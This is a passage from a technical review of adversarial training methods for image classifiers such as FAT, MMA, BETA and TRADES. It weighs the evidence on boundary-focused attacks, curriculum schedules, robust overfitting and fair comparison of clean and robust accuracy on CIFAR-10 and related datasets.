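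The best evidence that tighter bounds can help comes from *Tighter bounds lead to improved classifiers* (Le Roux, 2016), which deals with ordinary training. Cross-entropy is a tight bound on the expected error when the network gives every class the same probability, but a loose one for examples that it gets badly wrong. These examples dominate the gradient, so a model can waste capacity on them instead of using it for examples near the boundary, which it could more easily get right. FAT is meant to avoid a very similar problem with full-strength attacks.

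Le Roux trained linear models and tightened the bound at intervals. Tightening it 10 to 1,000 times lowered the test error from 36.3% to about 32.9% on one dataset and from 7.5% to 7.0% on MNIST. On a third dataset, tightening it 1,000 times lowered the error from 6.2% to 4.6%. On a fourth, where the model overfitted quickly, tightening made no difference.

These gains came mostly where the model was too simple for its data, and none of the experiments involved an attacker. Under adversarial training, small networks are also too simple for their data, but larger ones suffer from robust overfitting. Le Roux also warns that retightening the bound after every update is brittle, because an example that the model gets badly wrong early on then has almost no gradient, and the model may never learn it. FAT avoids this problem because it trains on such an image with the ordinary cross-entropy, but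 it therefore doesn't use the tighter bound that produced the gains.

### Why training at the boundary can work

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) provide a better justification in *MMA Training*, which presents a related method. They define an image's margin as the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify it, and prove that lowering the loss at exactly that perturbation, with a suitable learning rate, increases the margin. The proof uses the highest wrong-class score minus the correct class's score as the loss, and they show that cross-entropy gives a closely related gradient.

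Training on full-strength attacks doesn't have this guarantee when the boundary lies inside the box. Suppose an attacker can change one colour value by δ, up to a budget of 8, and the score gap is δ − 3, where a positive gap means the network is wrong. The margin is then 3, and the largest gap is 5, at δ = 8. A training step might change the gap to ⅔(δ − 2), which reduces the largest gap to 4 but shrinks the margin to 2. If the step had lowered the gap at δ = 3 instead, the network would be right at that point and the margin would have grown. Ding and colleagues conclude that training with a budget larger than the margin maximizes only an upper bound on the margin, so the margin itself may stay the same or shrink.

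They measured this on 500 CIFAR-10 training images, limiting the Euclidean length of the perturbation. After plain adversarial training, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after maximum-margin (MMA) training. Plain training had widened the margins of images that were already easy and left many hard ones at the boundary.

FAT's examples only approximate the ones in the proof. Ding and colleagues run PGD and then search along its direction for the point where the answer changes, while FAT stops at the first misclassified step, which may be well past the boundary and need not be the nearest mistake. Ding and colleagues also found that when they left out the clean loss on correctly classified images, the loss around those images became so flat that PGD was worse at locating the boundary. They solved this by giving clean images a third of the weight in the loss. Basic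 FAT has no clean loss term, so it could have the same problem, although raising τ moves its examples beyond the boundary.

MMA training improves accuracy only modestly over plain adversarial training. One MMA network reached 86.56% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 46.89% under a combination of direct and transferred PGD attacks with the usual budget. Plain adversarial training reached 85.14% and 46.47%. TRADES reached 84.92% and 52.92%, but its clean accuracy matches that of the model its designers released, so the TRADES result may come from a different network. Training at the boundary can therefore match full-strength training, but these results don't show that it gives a better combination of accuracies than TRADES.

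### Attackers want mistakes, not high loss

Zhang and colleagues also support the friendly objective by arguing that training should use the kind of example that attackers look for. An attacker wants the network to make a mistake and gains nothing by raising the loss further. Defences, however, train on the example with the highest loss, whatever the network predicts for it.

Robey and colleagues start from the same mismatch and show that it can make an attack miss a mistake. Suppose a network with ten classes gives the correct class a probability of 11% at one point in the box, one other class 9% and the remaining eight 10% each. The network is right at this point, with a loss of 2.21. At another point, it gives the correct class 49% and a wrong class 51%, so it is wrong even though its loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximizes the cross-entropy chooses the first point and misses the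 mistake. Robey and colleagues also construct a linear classifier with three classes for which the allowed perturbation with the highest loss leaves the answer correct, although another allowed perturbation makes it wrong.

Robey and colleagues propose nearly the opposite of FAT's remedy. The attacker maximizes the gap between the highest wrong-class score and the correct class's score, while the defender still minimizes the cross-entropy on the resulting example. Because the two optimize different quantities, the game is no longer zero-sum as it is in plain adversarial training, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Robey and colleagues prove that the perturbation with the largest gap fools the network whenever any allowed perturbation can. Their algorithm, BETA, searches for this perturbation by running a separate attack towards each wrong class and keeping the result with the largest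 gap.

So the two groups start from the same premise, but one trains on the mildest mistake in the box and the other on the most decisive one. Both choices are consistent with the premise, because any mistake satisfies an attacker who only wants mistakes. The choice between them depends on which example the network learns more from.

FAT also doesn't fix the failure in the ten-class example. It follows the cross-entropy gradient until the network makes a mistake, so it could climb towards the first point and never find the second. With only two classes, a higher cross-entropy always means a larger gap, so the failure can't occur, but FAT would still stop early. Early stopping therefore addresses a different problem from the mismatch that Robey and colleagues describe.

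Their results also count against the idea that decisive examples necessarily lower clean accuracy. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-18 at its best checkpoint. APGD is AutoAttack's version of PGD.

| Training attack | Clean | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71 | 44.36 |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02 | 41.44 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37 | 44.32 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11 | 45.27 |

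With ten steps, BETA gains 1.7 points of clean accuracy over PGD at almost the same robust accuracy, which is the kind of gain FAT is meant to achieve by weakening the attack. BETA's accuracy under APGD also fell by only 0.2 points between its best and last checkpoints, compared with 1.7 for PGD. However, BETA needs more computation because it runs nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10. Changing the number of steps still improves either clean accuracy or robustness and worsens the other, so BETA hasn't removed the conflict between them.

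### Cross-over mixture in the input space

Zhang and colleagues introduce cross-over mixture with a drawing of two classes of points on either side of a decision boundary. By the sixth of ten PGD steps, the attacked points have crossed the boundary and lie among the unmodified points of the other class. A network that trains on them has to give neighbouring points different labels. They argue that this makes the data very hard to fit and the network less accurate on clean inputs. They also argue that stopping the attack near the boundary prevents these problems.

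Basic adversarial training uses only attacked images, but fitting them could still conflict with fitting clean ones, because a low worst-case loss over an image's perturbation box implies a low loss on the clean image, which is also in the box. The first check is therefore whether images of different classes are close enough for their boxes to overlap.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured this on four datasets. For each image, they found the nearest training image of a different class, defining the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one colour value. The table gives the smallest distances, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

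| Dataset | Training to training | Test to training | Usual budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

(The SVHN figure leaves out three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257, and Restricted ImageNet has a few similar exceptions.)

Two boxes overlap only if their centres are less than 2ε apart. On CIFAR-10, 2ε is about 0.063, less than a third of the distance between the two closest training images of different classes. On the 0–255 scale, those two images differ by 54 in at least one colour value, and an attacker can change each value by at most 8. So even the strongest allowed attack can't place an image among training images of another class in the way the drawing shows.

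Yang and colleagues also prove that when classes are separated, a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Their classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. A perturbation smaller than half the gap between classes can't make another class nearer, so the answer stays correct. For the CIFAR-10 training images, half the gap is 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation limit.

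This result has limits, most of which Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The proof builds its classifier from every possible member of each class, but a developer has only a sample. Unseen images may also be closer together than those in the datasets. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that it is hard to learn a robust classifier that works well on new images, and that the amount of training data matters greatly. Separation therefore shows that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on the training images, but not that a network will learn a good boundary from them.

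Yang and colleagues found large gaps between training and test accuracy in adversarially trained networks. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed the gaps for TRADES. This suggests a different cause for the loss of clean accuracy. The network may fit the attacked training images well enough but generalize poorly from them.

### Mixture inside the network

Zhang and colleagues accept that the mixture may not appear in a deep network's input space, but say that it occurs in the outputs of intermediate layers. The distance measurements don't rule out this version of the argument, because a network can map two very different images to similar intermediate outputs.

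To show cross-over mixture, they trained an 8-layer network on unmodified CIFAR-10 images of birds and deer. They attacked the images with 20-step PGD, once in full and once with early stopping at τ = 0, and plotted the outputs of the sixth, seventh and eighth layers in two dimensions. The two classes were clearly separated for clean images, heavily mixed after the full attack and not significantly mixed after the early-stopped one. The plots looked similar for a 41-layer WideResNet trained on all ten classes, for which they plotted deer, horses and trucks.

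Much of this follows from how the experiment works. A network's last layers determine its prediction, so when an attack makes it confidently classify a bird as a deer, the output for that bird has to resemble a deer's. Early stopping ends the attack just after the prediction changes, which leaves the output near the boundary. The plots therefore confirm that both attacks worked as intended, but they don't show that the mixed examples are harder to learn from. The networks had also first been trained on clean images, which gives little resistance to attack. An adversarially trained network might show much less mixing under the same attack.

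A two-dimensional plot is also weak evidence of overlap in a layer with many more dimensions. Zhang and colleagues made their plots with principal component analysis and t-SNE. Principal component analysis keeps the two directions in which the outputs vary most. Classes that are separated in such a plot are also separated in the full layer, but classes that overlap in it may be well separated in another direction. t-SNE is designed to keep neighbouring points together, so it is better at revealing mixed neighbourhoods, but it distorts the distances between groups.

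Measurements in the full feature space also support the idea. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) assigned each input the class of the training image with the most similar internal features, and this was about as accurate as the network itself. This suggests that the network makes mistakes when an input's features are closest to those of another class. *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Feature Separability* (2022) reports that existing adversarial training methods separate classes poorly in feature space, for both clean and attacked images.

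These findings make it plausible that poor separation inside the network goes along with poor accuracy. They don't show that strong training attacks cause the poor separation, which would require comparing networks that differ only in attack strength. Both papers also propose a different cure, which is to change the training objective to pull each class together and push different classes apart. Training changes the layer, so mixture there is not a fixed obstacle, as overlapping boxes would be. Adversarial training is meant to teach the network to separate the mixed examples.

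### Training with a larger budget

If cross-over mixture does harm, a larger training budget should increase the harm. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 0.03 to 0.15, using either plain adversarial training or FAT at τ = 0, 1 and 3. The training attacks took at most ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. They tested every network with the usual budget of 8/255 (0.031).

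FAT had higher clean accuracy than plain training, and its lead widened as the training budget grew. The robust accuracy of plain training rose slightly at first, then fell sharply once the budget exceeded about 0.06, or about 0.03 on SVHN. FAT with τ = 0 or 1 avoided this drop under PGD, but FAT with τ = 3 also declined on CIFAR-10 above 0.09. Zhang and colleagues attribute all these declines to cross-over mixture.

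Yang and colleagues found that the boxes around the closest training images of different classes don't meet until the budget reaches 0.106 on CIFAR-10 and 0.047 on SVHN. Plain training failed well below both budgets, so overlap between the boxes around the original images can't explain where the collapse begins. The explanation must involve something that happens inside the network or in the course of training.

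FAT's success with a larger budget is also less surprising because it may use little of that budget. An image that the network misclassifies after two attack steps has moved by at most a fifth of the budget, apart from any random start. With a budget of 0.15, that is 0.03, about the usual full budget. Zhang and colleagues trained a WideResNet using FAT with a budget of 16/255, and it had 87.0% clean accuracy. Ding and colleagues trained a network using plain PGD with the same budget, and it had 68.9%. The networks and settings differ, but the 18-point gap suggests that the two networks were trained on very different perturbations.

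Larger training budgets did make FAT networks more robust under PGD-20 when Zhang and colleagues doubled the test budget to 16/255. But under the Carlini–Wagner attack at the usual test budget, both FAT and plain training did badly once the training budget exceeded about 0.075. In that range, accuracy under PGD kept rising while accuracy under Carlini–Wagner fell.

Zhang and colleagues explain that the two attacks search in different directions, so a network trained against one may not resist the other. That may be true, but both attacks stay within the same budget, so robust accuracy can't be higher than accuracy under the more successful attack. The rising PGD figures therefore overstate how robust these networks are, though FAT clearly preserves clean accuracy at large budgets.

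A rival explanation for the collapse is that a large budget stops the network from learning anything at the start. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* proves that for a linear classifier, once the budget is large enough, the best solution is to set all weights to zero, which gives every input the same scores. The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, but they behaved similarly in experiments. During the first 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10, networks with large budgets had small gradients and stayed close to their initial weights. In narrow networks, every unit in a layer can also output zero for every image, which makes the network's output constant and stops gradients from reaching earlier layers. FAT would avoid this problem because it begins much like ordinary training.

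An experiment by Ding and colleagues helps to separate the two explanations. They trained some networks with PGD at a fixed budget and others with a budget that grew steadily from zero to its full value over the first 50 epochs and then stayed there. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent, and the two attack columns use different test budgets.

| Training budget | Clean | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 |
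|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255, fixed | 68.86 | 46.09 | 22.73 |
| 16/255, gradual | 70.68 | 47.00 | 21.72 |
| 24/255, fixed | 10.90 | 10.34 | 10.00 |
| 24/255, gradual | 58.36 | 41.13 | 23.76 |

The network did little better than guessing among ten classes when it trained with a fixed budget of 24/255 (0.094). It learned when the budget increased gradually, even though it later trained on full-strength attacks with the same budget and no early stopping. Full-strength examples therefore don't prevent learning by themselves. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) is based on the same diagnosis and uses half the budget in the initial epochs before moving to larger budgets.

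A defender of cross-over mixture could reply that the gradual start gives the network time to learn features that a strong attack no longer mixes. This is reasonable, but it implies that mixture is a temporary problem caused by the network's poor early state. If so, preventing the collapse would not require FAT's rule of stopping the attack at misclassification throughout training.

The gradual start doesn't prevent the slower loss of clean accuracy, however. Clean accuracy was 85.63% with a budget of 8/255, 70.68% with 16/255 and 58.36% with 24/255. Mixture inside the network could contribute to this decline, but so could the difficulty of classifying correctly throughout a larger box. Measuring distances between classes in the full feature space of these networks, at several points in training, would help distinguish the two causes. Zhang and colleagues show plots only for networks that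 started on clean images and used the usual budget.

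## Does the order of attacks matter, or only their average strength?

A gradual start rescued Ding and colleagues' network at a budget of 24/255, but at the usual 8/255 plain adversarial training already works, so a schedule has no such failure to prevent. If it still improves the results, there are three likely reasons:

- An easier start. Weak early attacks lead the network to better weights, and the benefit lasts after the attacks reach full strength.
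- A weaker average. The network trains on milder attacks overall, which raises clean accuracy and costs robustness, as lowering β does in TRADES.
- Delayed overfitting. A schedule postpones robust overfitting, so its last checkpoint looks better than the last checkpoint of plain training.

The literature often doesn't separate the effect of attack order from that of average attack strength. For example, in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021) credit curriculum methods with better clean accuracy, possibly because early attacks are weak, and with less overfitting, but don't distinguish between order and average strength.

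Two controls would help separate the effect of attack order from that of average strength. One is to train on the same attack strengths in random order, and the other is to compare the networks at their most robust checkpoints instead of their last ones.

| Source of the gain | Same strengths in random order | Best checkpoint of each network |
|---|---|---|
| Easier start | Gain disappears | Gain remains |
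| Weaker average | Gain remains | Gain remains |
| Delayed overfitting | Depends on how many strong attacks come late | Gain disappears |

Reversing the order of attacks is a poor control because the network would finish training on clean images and could lose its robustness for that reason alone. A fair shuffle should therefore leave the last epochs unchanged. For DAT, one could shuffle the thresholds of the first 100 epochs and keep the last 20 at zero. FAT is harder to shuffle because its misclassification rule keeps early attacks short regardless of τ.

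### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

The choice of checkpoint can matter more than the training method. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and tested the network throughout with ten-step PGD. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the learning rate was first cut at epoch 100, and fell to 48.6% by the end of training. With TRADES, it fell from 55.9% to 49.4% on the same dataset. Plain adversarial training also lost almost 7 points between the best and final checkpoints on both SVHN and CIFAR-100, and 23 points on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255.

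At its best checkpoint, plain adversarial training reached 57.7% accuracy under the 20-step attack used in the TRADES paper, slightly more than the 56.6% reported there for TRADES on the same architecture. Rice and colleagues chose this checkpoint using the test images, which could inflate its accuracy, but the effect is probably small. With a ResNet-18, choosing the checkpoint on 1,000 held-out images gave 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint on the test set. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone matches the gains of almost all recent improvements to adversarial training.

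An eight-point drop is nearly three times DAT's reported lead of 2.9 points on the WideResNet. The baseline in that comparison scored 45.8% under PGD-20, which is much closer to the end of Rice and colleagues' curve than to its peak. DAT's lead on CIFAR-10 became a deficit when Sitawarin and colleagues used the best checkpoint for every method, although their stronger test attack may explain part of the change.

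Preventing overfitting doesn't require weaker attacks. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) replaced the cross-entropy loss with a squared loss and varied the learning rate smoothly over a single cycle, which made the final checkpoint about as good as an early-stopped one. The smooth schedule alone was not enough, which agrees with Rice and colleagues' finding that networks still overfit under smoother learning-rate schedules.

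### Starting with clean images

The simplest schedule has only two levels, no attack and full attack. Gupta and colleagues use this schedule in delayed adversarial training, which is unrelated to DAT. The network trains on clean images until its training loss levels off, then switches to ten-step PGD for the remaining epochs.

Gupta and colleagues motivated this by attacking a finished, adversarially trained WideResNet with images crafted against its own earlier checkpoints. The finished network classified the images from early epochs almost as accurately as clean ones. They took this to mean that early attacks contribute little to robustness. But training on an attack can help an early network even if the attack no longer fools the finished one.

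Their training runs are better evidence. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Network | Checkpoint | Plain | Clean start |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | Final | 86.8 / 48.5 | 87.9 / 49.7 |
| WideResNet | Stopped early | 87.1 / 49.2 | 87.9 / 53.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Final | 75.2 / 41.0 | 74.4 / 41.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Stopped early | 73.2 / 42.3 | 72.2 / 41.6 |
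| ResNet-18 | Final | 73.8 / 37.0 | 72.8 / 40.4 |
| ResNet-18 | Stopped early | 71.0 / 40.6 | 69.9 / 41.1 |

On the ResNet-18, the clean start leads by 3.4 points of robust accuracy at the end of training but by 0.5 with early stopping, as we would expect if the clean start delays overfitting. On the ResNet-50, it leads by 0.1 points at the end of training and trails by 0.7 with early stopping.

Delayed overfitting could also explain the WideResNet results, although the growth of the lead from 1.2 points to 4.4 seems to contradict it. The stopping rule ends training when the loss on clean test images levels off after the first cut in the learning rate, which is not necessarily at the most robust checkpoint. The reported training times imply that both WideResNets stopped around epoch 115, about 15 epochs after that cut. Plain training may already have been past its peak by then, while the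 other network had faced only about 30 epochs of attacks. That network later fell to 49.7%, so it overfitted too. Confirming this explanation would require the best checkpoint of each run.

These results also count against the simplest version of the weaker-average explanation. By the same estimate, the WideResNet trained on clean images for about 86 of 155 epochs, which cut the average attack strength by more than half. Yet its clean accuracy rose by only about a point, and the two smaller networks lost about a point. Attack strength in the last part of training apparently affects clean accuracy much more than the average over all epochs does.

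The clean start did better on CIFAR-100. It raised clean accuracy by 2.4 points on the ResNet-50 and 2.0 on the ResNet-18, while robust accuracy stayed at 15.2% and 14.2%. All three schemes are meant to produce this kind of gain, but Gupta and colleagues report only final checkpoints for this dataset.

The switch to adversarial training can also come too late. When Gupta and colleagues switched after the learning rate had dropped, both accuracies suffered, probably because the updates were too small for the network to adapt. In *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023), training on clean images for the first 100 or 140 of 200 epochs cut training time to 64% or 49% of the original without a loss of performance. If a clean start and a full-strength start end at about the same accuracy, the strength of early attacks makes little difference at the usual budget. Starting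 clean is then a good way to save computation, but the similar results are evidence against the idea that strong early attacks do lasting harm.

### Raising the budget gradually

The theoretical case for an easier start comes from *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*. It bounds how much the gradient of the worst-case loss can change between two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂:

$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1) - \nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \;\le\; L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$$

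The constants L_θθ and L_θx limit how fast the gradient changes with the weights and with the image. Only the first term vanishes as the two weight settings approach each other, so the gradient can still change abruptly under a large budget. In the experiments, large budgets also left the gradients large at the end of training, when the network should have been converging.

If a schedule ends at full strength, an easier start can affect the full-strength phase only through the weights the network has when that phase begins. It can't smooth the loss in that phase. The easier start therefore helps only if those weights lead to a better solution and later training doesn't move the network away from it.

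To test this, the study compared a constant budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with budgets that rose from zero over the first 100 of 200 epochs, either linearly or along a cosine curve. VGG is an older, simpler design than ResNet. The APGD attacks take 100 steps, and all figures are percentage accuracies.

| Network | Budget | Clean | PGD-10 | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | Constant | 71.75 | 43.78 | 41.82 | 41.35 |
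| VGG | Cosine | 74.94 | 43.94 | 42.17 | 41.12 |
| VGG | Linear | 76.44 | 43.91 | 42.26 | 41.61 |
| ResNet-18 | Constant | 81.38 | 45.00 | 42.74 | 43.40 |
| ResNet-18 | Cosine | 81.57 | 46.05 | 43.84 | 44.23 |
| ResNet-18 | Linear | 81.45 | 46.54 | 44.31 | 44.55 |

Compared with the cosine schedule, the linear schedule gives VGG almost five points more clean accuracy at about the same robustness, and gives ResNet-18 over a point more robustness at about the same clean accuracy. Neither gain seems to come from trading one accuracy for the other. The attack averages 75% of the full budget under the linear schedule and about 68% under the cosine one. If average strength determined clean accuracy, the cosine networks should have more of it because their attacks are weaker on average, but VGG has less and ResNet-18 has about the same.

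Delayed overfitting remains a possible explanation, because these results all come from final checkpoints. The ResNet-18 trained with a constant budget reached 45.0% under ten-step PGD, eight points below Rice and colleagues' early-stopped ResNet-18. The networks and settings differ, but with a gap that large, overfitting could easily produce a one-point advantage. Delayed overfitting is a less plausible explanation of VGG's clean accuracy, since robust overfitting mainly lowers accuracy under attack.

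The evidence for an easier start is stronger when the budget is large for the network. On MNIST with a budget of 0.4, the narrowest networks failed to learn with a constant budget but reached competitive accuracy with either schedule. Overfitting can't explain this difference, because the failed networks never learned anything. Gradually raising the learning rate while keeping the budget constant gave worse results at a low final rate and sometimes failed to converge at higher ones, so weak early attacks matter, not just small early updates.

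Work on related problems has found similar results. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) perturbs the inside of the network instead of its inputs. Raising the strength during training beat keeping it constant at every noise level tested, and the advantage grew with the noise. The paper attributes this to small gradients early in training. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports that removing a linear increase in the budget made training erratic and lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

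### Hard images late in training

A schedule could also work by changing how much the network learns from particular images. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by their average loss under attack over all training epochs, then trained a ResNet-18 with PGD on the 10,000 easiest, 10,000 random ones or the 10,000 hardest.

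Robust accuracy on the test set didn't decline during training on the easiest images, but it did during training on random ones. With the hardest images, training failed and overfitting was more severe. An estimated upper limit on how fast the networks' outputs can change with the input was about six times higher after training on random images than on easy ones, and 39 times higher after training on hard ones.

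These sets differ in more than difficulty. The easiest images of a class look very similar, while the hardest are more varied, and some are ambiguous or mislabelled. Liu and colleagues therefore also trained on the full dataset and tracked ten groups of images sorted by difficulty. The network fitted the easy groups first. Its loss on the hard groups fell fastest late in training, as robust error on the test set rose. They also proved, for a linear model on simulated data, that training on harder examples gives a higher robust error and that the difference grows with the budget.

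On this account, CAT and DAT would postpone overfitting rather than prevent it, because their attacks end at full strength. FAT probably gives its shortest attacks to the hard images, so it could reduce overfitting throughout training, and the order of attacks would contribute little to that reduction.

Liu and colleagues tried a version of this without scheduling attack strength. They started from a fast training method that reuses each image's perturbation from the previous epoch, and gave less weight to images whose correct label had a low probability under attack. A WideResNet trained this way reached 46.15% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.48% for the original method. The 44.48% figure comes from RobustBench, so other differences in training may contribute to the gap. They also found that adding harder images to the training set could help, but only with early stopping, which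 suggests that hard images are useful until the network starts to memorise them.

### Shuffling the order

*When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, 2020) tested whether order matters in ordinary curriculum learning, which orders images instead of attacks. It compared easy-first, hard-first and random orders over thousands of orderings, with the training set growing over time in each case. On standard datasets, random order did as well as the others or better, so any benefit came from the growing training set. Easy-first order helped only when training time was short or the data were noisy.

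*An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) derives a similar result for a simple model in which one network learns from another. In one standard training setting, order gave no benefit unless the training method explicitly linked the easy and hard phases. Adversarial training could be an exception, because it is slow to fit and some of its hardest images are mislabelled. Wu found a benefit under similar conditions.

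The closest experiment with attacks is in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025), which used adversarial training to adapt networks pretrained without attacks to small datasets. Its schedule uses no attack for 12 epochs, raises the attack budget steadily until epoch 37 and keeps it at full strength until epoch 50. On a dataset of 100 aircraft variants, a Swin transformer trained with a fixed budget of 4/255 reached 7.7% clean and 4.8% robust accuracy. With the schedule rising to the same budget, it reached 73.8% and 32.0%.

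Ngnawé and colleagues also tried drawing each epoch's budget at random between zero and the full value. This averages half the full budget, almost exactly the same as their schedule. The random version still often adapted poorly, except on relatively easy datasets. The researchers attribute the poor adaptation to strong attacks early in training. A weaker average can't account for the difference, and delayed overfitting is also an unlikely explanation, since they report negligible overfitting.

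This is good evidence that order can matter, but the random draws aren't quite a shuffle of the schedule's budgets. The schedule spends about a quarter of its epochs on clean images and another quarter at full strength, while random draws are rarely at either extreme.

The benefit of the schedule also depended on the starting network. When the pretrained network was already robust, a fixed budget worked well, and the schedule mostly raised clean accuracy while lowering robustness. For a robust ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, the schedule raised clean accuracy on the aircraft data from 78.3% to 80.2% but lowered robust accuracy from 62.0% to 49.7%. Order seems to matter most when strong early attacks would keep the network from learning the task. DAT also did best under that condition in Sitawarin and colleagues' tests.

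Nobody appears to have run the decisive control for CAT, DAT or FAT, which would change the order of attacks while keeping their average strength fixed, in networks trained from scratch at the usual budget. CAT came close by comparing batch mixing with and without the curriculum, but quantization reverses the result. Wang and colleagues tested FGSM followed by PGD but did not try placing the FGSM epochs at other times.

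To test whether order matters, someone would need to train the same network with a rising schedule, with the same strengths shuffled, and with a constant strength equal to their average, then choose each checkpoint on held-out images and test it with AutoAttack. Until someone runs this experiment, delayed overfitting is the simplest explanation for small gains in robust accuracy at 8/255, especially when a paper reports only the final checkpoint.

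## What higher clean accuracy at equal robustness means

At the usual budget, a weaker training attack is useful only if it leads to a better combination of clean and robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed FAT, conclude that it does, and that networks can become robust "without compromising the natural generalization", meaning clean accuracy. This is literally false, because their highest clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 89.9%, while an ordinarily trained WideResNet reaches about 95%. The claim to test is that FAT loses less clean accuracy than other methods at the same robust accuracy.

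### Comparing a network with a curve

Most adversarial training methods have a setting that trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy, such as β in TRADES or τ in FAT. Any method can also make this trade by changing the training budget ε, which *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) describes as the straightforward choice. Raising ε can lower clean accuracy much more than it raises robust accuracy. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), the ReBAT method had 82.1% clean accuracy. Raising its training budget to 10/255 after the first cut in the learning rate lowered that to 77.6%, and raised robust accuracy by one point under PGD-20 and 0.2 points under AutoAttack.

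A baseline with such a setting produces a whole curve of accuracy pairs, and a new network has to beat the curve. Let C(s) and R(s) be the baseline's clean and robust accuracy at setting s. The best clean accuracy that the baseline can reach while keeping a robust accuracy of at least r is

$$A(r) = \max_{s:\; R(s) \ge r} C(s)$$

A new network with clean accuracy c and robust accuracy r has higher clean accuracy at equal robustness if c − A(r) is positive.

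A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES reaches 82.9% clean accuracy and 50.3% accuracy under PGD-20 with β = 4, and 81.7% and 50.6% with β = 5. If a paper presented the first network as a new method and compared it only with the second, it would seem to gain 1.2 points of clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness. However, c − A(r) would be zero, because both networks lie on the TRADES curve.

The robust accuracy lost for each added point of clean accuracy also grows as clean accuracy rises. *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2023) fitted a curve to the clean and AutoAttack accuracies of 22 published CIFAR-10 models and their own. By their equation, one more point of clean accuracy corresponds to a loss of about 0.7 points of robust accuracy at 85% clean accuracy and about 3.6 points at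 89%.

Scores that combine the two accuracies hide this. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) ranks methods by both the ordinary mean and the harmonic mean of clean and AutoAttack accuracy. The ordinary mean weights the two accuracies equally, so a developer can raise it without improving the method, by moving to the part of the curve where gaining a point of one accuracy loses a point of the other. Suzuki and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring a model's distance from their fitted curve. But that curve mixes models from many groups with different training settings, so it can't replace a baseline trained under matched conditions. It does show that some baselines are low. The model from Mądry and colleagues lies about 4.5 points below the curve at the same clean accuracy, so a method can beat that model and still be worse than the typical trade-off.

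### What has to stay the same

Two networks are comparable only if they face the same attack with the same budget, and share an architecture, training data and a rule for choosing the checkpoint. Differences in any of these can be as large as the gains under discussion:

- The published PGD-20 accuracy of the TRADES WideResNet is 56.61%. When Zhang and colleagues tested the released network with a random starting point, they measured 57.18%. Its FGSM accuracy changed from 61.06% to 67.00%.
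- With a deeper WideResNet (58 layers instead of 34), FAT for TRADES reached 87.09% clean accuracy and 57.17% under PGD-20 with a random start. Next to the smaller TRADES network, this would look like two points of clean accuracy for free.
- RST, a method that trains on additional unlabelled images, reached 89.69% clean accuracy and 62.60% under PGD-20 in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020). Plain adversarial training on the standard images reached 86.07% and 56.10%, with a slightly deeper network.
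- The TRADES result comes from an early checkpoint, and Rice and colleagues found that it relies heavily on that choice.

Less visible settings can also affect clean accuracy. Batch normalization layers rescale a network's internal values using either the statistics of the current batch or averages collected during training. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* compared the two options for generating the training attacks. On six architectures, the stored averages raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points, while accuracy under PGD-10 and AutoAttack changed by less than 0.6 points. This gain is about as large as FAT's, so researchers who compare methods without holding the setting fixed could attribute the gain to the wrong cause.

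### FAT's published results

The table gives Zhang and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 results, in per cent. All networks are WideResNets, and the test budget is 0.031 or 8/255, which are almost identical. The baselines come from other groups' papers and released models. FAT's figures are medians over repeated training runs, shown with their standard deviations.

| Training | Training budget | Clean | PGD-20 | Carlini–Wagner |
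|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8/255 | 87.30 | 45.80 | 46.80 |
| FAT | 8/255 | 89.34 ± 0.22 | 46.13 ± 0.41 | 46.82 ± 0.52 |
| FAT | 16/255 | 87.00 ± 0.20 | 49.86 ± 0.33 | 48.65 ± 0.18 |
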